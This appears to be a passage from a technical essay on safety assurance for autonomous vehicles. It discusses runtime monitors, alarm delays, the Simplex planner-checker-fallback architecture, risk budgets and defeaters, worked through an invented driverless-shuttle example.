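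A broken assumption does not necessarily mean danger, so an alarm for every one would be too cautious. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the accuracy of its distance measurements doesn't matter, but whether it has missed an obstacle does. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore combine the monitors in a logical formula that depends on the situation. The printed formula contradicts their explanation, because it checks for missed obstacles only when the vehicle has already detected an obstacle, and for false alarms only when it hasn't. A monitor built from this formula would therefore fail to check for a missed obstacle, the more dangerous error, when the vehicle has detected nothing.

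The method is meant to calculate the probability that all the relevant assumptions hold, which is a lower limit on the probability that the mission is safe. This is difficult because the assumptions often fail together, as when murky water causes both missed obstacles and wrong distances. The paper describes a plan that had not been fully implemented, and it leaves open how confidence that the assumptions hold now could support a claim about the next hour.

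Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, connect a monitor directly to a claim in a safety case. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. The monitor then checks each camera frame and records a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones present. After every ten frames, it updates the belief, disbelief and uncertainty attached to the claim.

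They rejected ordinary Bayesian updating because it reacts too slowly. If the software missed ten cones in a row, a Bayesian estimate based on the 2,440 tests would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%, because it treats the detection rate as constant and old tests as being as relevant as new ones. Their rule instead lowers belief immediately after a violation, then restores it slowly. The resulting number is useful as a warning, but an assessor can't use it as a probability in a horizon claim.

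The rule was tested in a driving simulator, which gives the monitor the true position of every cone. In a real car, the monitor would need another source, such as a second sensor or a map, to identify the cones the car has missed. The rule also assumes that the ten-frame windows are independent, although a cone hidden in one window is likely to be hidden in the next.

A monitor with one overall score can miss a change in the mix of situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weights the records by how often each combination occurs. If fog becomes more common, the weights change and the old evidence remains usable, as long as performance within each combination stays the same. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles with eight situations, the estimates approached the known failure rates.

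They also applied the method to an image-recognition program and real road photographs from the BDD100K dataset.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The combined figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. But the fog estimate is based on only 22 people, and splitting the data into finer categories leaves even less in each. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the program missed it. The method also depends on recognising the conditions correctly. When Herd, Kelly and Trapp deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

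### How long before an alarm?

Until a monitor detects a change, the vehicle relies on a bound that may no longer apply. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the monitor will detect the change within a fixed time after it occurs.

The delay depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Suppose a detector normally misses an object in 1% of frames, independently, and a dirty lens raises this to 10%. A monitor that can recognise misses keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 10 after a miss (the ratio of 10% to 1%) and by 10/11 after a hit (the ratio of 90% to 99%), and resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It raises the alarm when the score reaches some level A.

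While the lens is clean, the score is a supermartingale between resets. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 1 in A chance of reaching A after each reset, so false alarms come at least A frames apart on average. At ten frames a second, A has to be 36 million to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours on average. The table shows how long the alarm takes at that threshold.

| Change | Time to the alarm |
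|---|---|
| Detector misses everything | 0.8 seconds |
| Miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, average | About 12 seconds |
| Miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, with δ = one in a million | About 70 seconds |

At 60 km/h, a car covers about 200 metres in 12 seconds, so this monitor can't protect the car from the first obstacle it meets with a dirty lens. The monitor can only limit how long the car drives with one. The traffic-cone monitor waits for a window of ten frames before it updates, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest that operators respond only to a persistent drop, to avoid switching back and forth. Both precautions lengthen the delay.

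Changes in the rate of rare events take much longer to detect. Suppose a software update raises a fleet's death rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the company starts a similar monitor on the day of the release. This monitor needs no resets, because the company knows when the change may have occurred. If the company accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and runs 10,000 vehicles for ten hours a day, the monitor would detect the change after about four weeks on average, by which time about three people would have died. To detect the change sooner, the company has to monitor more frequent events, such as hard braking or missed objects.

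## How can both kinds of guarantee serve in one safety argument?

Suppose that a town wants to run ten driverless shuttles on a fixed route at up to 20 km/h. A theorem shows that their planner almost surely approaches the best possible path if it can search forever, and a proof shows that their brakes stop them within a few seconds. The operator can use both results in one safety argument, but for different claims. (The shuttles and their figures are invented.)

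### A claim with an expiry date

The claim "the shuttles are safe" does not specify a time period. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the problem with a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the light works. A reviewer objects that any of them might fail soon. The electrician then has to state how long the light should last and under what pattern of use, and find evidence that it will.

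The shuttle operator's top claim could be that, with the present software and on the approved route, the fleet has at most a 0.002 chance of causing a death in its next 20,000 hours of operation. Ten shuttles would reach that total in a year if each ran 2,000 hours. The limit of 0.002 is the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour multiplied by 20,000 hours. The claim expires after 20,000 hours or twelve months, or when the operator changes the software or the route, whichever comes first. A clean record may then support a longer claim, as in staged deployment.

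In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend putting a required probability in the claim, so that the argument has to support it. The supporting claims then need numbers too.

| Claim | Type | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet causes no death in 20,000 hours, except with probability at most 0.002 | Horizon claim | The claims below |
| The planner delivers a plan within 100 milliseconds, except once in 100 million decisions | Deadline claim | Timing tests |
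| The checker rejects every plan that would leave too little room to stop | Safety property | Proof and sensor tests |
| The fallback stops the shuttle within 2.6 seconds, except once in 36,000 calls | Deadline claim | Proof and brake tests |
| The argument covers every way in which a shuttle could kill someone | Side-claim | Hazard analysis |

A *side-claim* justifies a step in the reasoning, here the step from a list of dangers to the safety of the whole fleet. The table is shortened, and a full case would also cover matters such as steering and doors.

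### What a limit theorem can contribute

A limit theorem can help the designers choose a method. For example, they might choose RRT* over RRT because only RRT* converges to the best cost. This check can rule out a poor method early, but passing it does not support any of the numbers in the table. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) similarly points out that a controller that always returns a vehicle to its intended path eventually may still let it swerve out of its lane first.

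A convergence check can also reject the better method. Suppose the shuttle estimates the road's grip ten times a second. An average of all past readings converges if the grip never changes, but after a million readings it would hardly react to ice. An estimate that moves 10% of the way towards each new reading keeps following the noise and never settles, but it covers 90% of a sudden change in 2.2 seconds. The designers should therefore require convergence only for quantities that stay fixed on the route.

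A theorem can also give a rate of convergence once the designers have established its constants. Suppose each shuttle works out its position before it leaves the depot, and its error shrinks by an average of at least 1% a step, like that of the robot described earlier. The shuttle must then wait three minutes for the error to stay below a centimetre, except with probability one in a million. But ten shuttles that each start up 250 times a year make 2,500 starts, so the one-in-a-million allowances would add up to 0.0025, more than the whole fleet's limit of 0.002. Waiting another 69 seconds cuts the allowance per start to one in a billion and the yearly total to 2.5 in a million.

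The result depends on the 1% rate. If the error falls by only 0.5% a step, the same wait guarantees only that the chance of a larger error is below about 1 in 3,000. The safety case therefore needs evidence for the rate as well as a proof of the theorem.

Finally, a limit theorem can support a claim about performance when safety depends on something else. RRT* can make the shuttle's routes shorter and smoother, while a separate mechanism prevents collisions. This fits the approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), which encourages engineers to focus on "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

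### A planner, a checker and a fallback

The *Simplex architecture* provides such a mechanism. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system runs. Its three parts in the shuttle are a planner that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback that brakes to a halt, and a checker that decides whether the planner or the fallback controls the vehicle.

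The checker relies on a set of *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose when to switch. The designers shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the system could move in one time step, and the checker switches to the fallback as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

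Suppose the shuttle brakes at 2.4 m/s², gentle enough for standing passengers, after an effective delay of a quarter of a second. From 20 km/h it stops in 2.6 seconds and 7.8 metres. It covers another 0.56 metres in one 100-millisecond cycle, so the checker must call the fallback while a stationary obstacle is still at least 8.4 metres away.

The proof of safety works one cycle at a time. The shuttle starts with room to stop. In each cycle, the checker accepts a plan only if the shuttle will still have room to stop at the end of the cycle. If the plan is unacceptable or late, the fallback brakes, and the shuttle has room to stop because it had room at the end of the previous cycle. The shuttle therefore has room to stop in every cycle, whatever the planner does, so the proof holds even if the planner has only a limit guarantee or no guarantee at all.

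The proof assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle, that the brakes work as specified, and that pedestrians move no faster than the designers allowed for. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar saw such proofs as dependent on context rather than absolute. The experts thought a formal model of a neural network was unlikely to become feasible, but saw a use for formal methods in monitors and in the protective software around a learned component.

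Later designs differ mainly in how the checker decides when to switch. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the checker computes every position the vehicle could soon reach. It switches to the safety controller if any of these overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. If the computed set is too large, the vehicle will stop unnecessarily, and if it leaves out a reachable position, the vehicle may crash. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the fallback's recoverable states limits how well any switching rule can work.

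Researchers also disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive proof about the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that requires no proof about the fallback. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, uses a fixed fallback manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In the shuttle, the checker could require a complete stopping plan with every new driving plan and test both. If either failed, the shuttle would follow the stopping plan that the checker had accepted one cycle earlier. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture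 is safe even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands, so the fallback can be a neural network.

### How often may the fallback fail?

At ten decisions a second, the planner makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Let q be the chance that a plan is late and f the chance that the fallback then fails. If every such failure kills someone, which is a cautious assumption, the expected number of deaths per hour from this cause is

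36,000 × q × f

The table shows how small f has to be to keep this below 10⁻⁷. Its last column gives the number of failure-free test stops that would support the value of f with 95% statistical confidence.

| Chance that a plan is late | Fallback calls per hour | Allowed failures per call | Test stops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0036 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 108,000 |
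| 1 in 100 million | 0.00036 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,800 |

At one stop a minute, 10.8 million stops would take about 20 years, but 10,800 would take at most a week and a half, even with long maintenance breaks. Improving the planner therefore makes the fallback much easier to test. To show with the same confidence that at most one plan in 100 million is late, the testers need the planner to produce 300 million plans on time, which takes about 8,300 hours on one computer or 35 days on ten. That is far less than the 30 million hours needed to test the whole shuttle directly.

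A faster planner also protects passengers by reducing emergency stops, any of which could throw a standing passenger to the floor. The fleet would make about 7,200 emergency stops a year if one plan in 100,000 were late, but only about seven if one in 100 million were.

The system also calls the fallback when the checker rejects a plan. If the checker rejects one plan in a million, rejections alone cause 0.036 calls an hour. The allowed failure rate per call is then about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, even if no plan is late. To benefit from better timing, the designers must also reduce rejections.

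The convergence theorem for RRT* does not give a value for q. Xu and colleagues explain that q is hard to measure on modern hardware, because memory caches and other features make running times vary widely, and rare runs take very long. They suggest tolerating some late results if the vehicle stays safe. For example, the shuttle could follow its last accepted plan through two late cycles and call the fallback only after a third, but it would then need about 1.1 metres more room to stop.

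If q is 1 in 100,000 and lateness were independent from cycle to cycle, the probability of three late plans in a row would be 10⁻¹⁵. But a crowded crossing that delays one plan will probably delay the next. If each late plan has a one-half chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only four times better than calling the fallback after the first late plan.

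### Failures that come together

The multiplication requires the chance that the fallback fails *when the planner is late*, which may be much higher than its average failure rate. Suppose that it rains heavily for 1% of the time, that all the late plans occur in that rain, and that the fallback fails on 2.8% of calls in the rain and never in the dry. Tests spread evenly over the year would give an average f of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. With one late plan in 100 million, this appears to meet the target exactly. The true risk is

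36,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.028 ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 100 times the target. The testers should therefore test the fallback in the conditions that make the planner late.

A single fault can also disable both parts at once. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the checker and the fallback run correctly in every cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one can make the vehicle unsafe. If such a fault stops all the shuttle's software once in a million hours and always kills someone, it adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk per hour, and improving q or f cannot reduce that addition. The designers could run the fallback on a separate computer with its own power supply, but the two computers might still share a design flaw.

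Shared perception is harder to avoid because a checker for a road vehicle usually needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as the planner does (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). If each independently misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 10⁻⁸. If the checker also misses just 1% of the pedestrians the planner misses, that probability rises to 10⁻⁶. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) gives guidance on combining different designs to limit such overlaps.

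Two safeguards can also interfere with each other while both are working. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby consider a system with two parts, either of which is enough for safety. The argument must cover the cases where only the first part works, only the second works, and both work. The shuttle's planner might steer around a cyclist while the fallback brakes in a straight line, so the designers must show that the planner and the fallback can't both control the wheels at the same time.

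### A risk budget

The limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour covers deaths from all causes, so late plans can account for only part of it. The operator might divide it as follows.

| Cause of a death | Share per hour |
|---|---|
| Fallback fails after a late or rejected plan | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Checker accepts an unsafe plan | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Planner and checker both miss a road user | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Brakes, steering or power fail | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
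| Reserve for causes that nobody has listed | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 10⁻⁷ |

The shares can be added whether or not the causes are independent. If late plans and rejected plans each occur once in 100 million decisions, the first share allows the fallback to fail once in 36,000 calls. Dividing the budget equally would be simpler, but it would give the brakes, which engineers know how to make reliable, more than they need and leave too little for perception.

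The operator can also divide the risk over time. Suppose the fleet runs for 2,000 of its 20,000 hours on icy roads, where its hazard rate is three times as high. The year's risk still stays within 0.002 if the rate is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on ice and 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ otherwise. A regulator may reject this division, because passengers on an icy day face two and a half times the EU's indicative rate.

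A total limit of 0.002 for all future years would be much harder to meet. The operator could allow half of it in the first year, a quarter in the second and so on, which would keep the total within 0.002. But by the tenth year the limit would be about 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, which no test could support. An expiry date avoids this by requiring new evidence and a new decision for each period.

An assessor also needs to combine the doubts about the claims, separately from the risks. Bloomfield and Rushby give two methods in their paper on confidence. If the assessor is 99% confident in each of ten supporting claims, multiplying these figures gives 90.4% confidence in the top claim, provided that each figure assumes the other claims are true. Adding the ten 1% doubts gives at most 10% doubt, and so at least 90% confidence, without that condition.

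Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on the absolute values of calculated confidence figures. For example, deleting part of an argument also removes the doubts in that part, so the calculated confidence rises unless someone reassesses what remains. They also cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who made small changes to the worked examples of 12 methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assess the logic of an argument first and use the figures mainly to compare its parts.

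### Doubts about a theorem

Assurance 2.0 records each doubt as a defeater attached to the step it challenges. Until someone resolves the doubt, the method's supporting software marks the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. The designers can refute the defeater with evidence, change the shuttle or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt if its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough.

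The shuttle's theorems might produce the following record.

| Assumption | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can search for ever | It stops after 100 milliseconds | Confirmed: the theorem now supports only the performance claim |
| The position error shrinks on every part of the route | Satellite signals fail in tunnels | Refuted: the route has no tunnels |
| The shuttle can brake at 2.4 m/s² | Wet leaves may halve its braking | Confirmed: the speed limit falls in autumn |
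| The checker runs in every cycle | It shares an operating system with the planner | Confirmed: the checker moves to a separate computer |

The third row changes the calculation as well as the record. On leaves that halve the braking, the shuttle would need 14.2 metres instead of 7.8 to stop from 20 km/h. To stop within the original 7.8 metres, it must drive no faster than about 14.5 km/h. The team keeps the old defeater in the record so nobody later restores the higher speed without noticing why it changed.

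If the satellite signal fails, the position error may still shrink, because the shuttle may recognise nearby buildings. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark a claim as unsupported, rather than false, when one of its assumptions is false. The team must then find another argument for the claim or test it directly.

Small residual doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings that a program-checking tool can't settle, so people have to review them by hand. Ten such doubts might be acceptable where 100 would not be, so the team has to track their number. To find defeaters, the team could start from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts those found in published safety cases into types, although its usefulness to practitioners still needs testing.

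### The hazards that nobody listed

Critics object that a table of small numbers gives a false impression of completeness. The four listed causes in the risk budget add up to 9 × 10⁻⁸, but a single unlisted cause could push the true risk far above the target. The reserve of 10⁻⁸ does not solve this, because operating experience could support it only after about 300 million hours without a death from an unlisted cause, and the fleet runs for 20,000 hours a year. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby accept that no hazard analysis can be declared perfect.

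Defenders of numbers reply that the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. With one late plan in 100 million, the shuttle calls the fallback 0.00036 times an hour. If the fallback always failed on those calls, the risk would be 3,600 times the whole target. The assumption that the fallback works when the planner is late therefore needs much stronger evidence than an assumption whose failure would double the risk. An assessor who saw only the words "the fallback is reliable" could not tell how reliable it had to be, or that a slower planner would make the requirement 1,000 times stricter. But this reply applies only to assumptions included in the calculation.

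The operator could instead make a mainly qualitative argument, for example by showing that no single fault can cause a death, that the checker and the planner use different sensors, and that reviewers have answered every serious defeater. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a related split among researchers. Some treat a safety case as a model for computation, while others treat it mainly as a way for people to communicate. On the second view, numerical analyses belong in the evidence rather than in the structure of the argument.

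A qualitative argument avoids invented precision about software and unknown hazards, but it is no better at finding those hazards, and it helps the designers less in deciding whether to work next on the planner, the brakes or the sensors. For the shuttle, the stronger choice is to put numbers on events that testers can count, such as late plans and failed stops, and to argue in words that the list of hazards is complete. The operator should then present the reserve as a judgement rather than a measurement, and reopen the whole argument if a shuttle has an accident or near miss from a cause that is not on the list.
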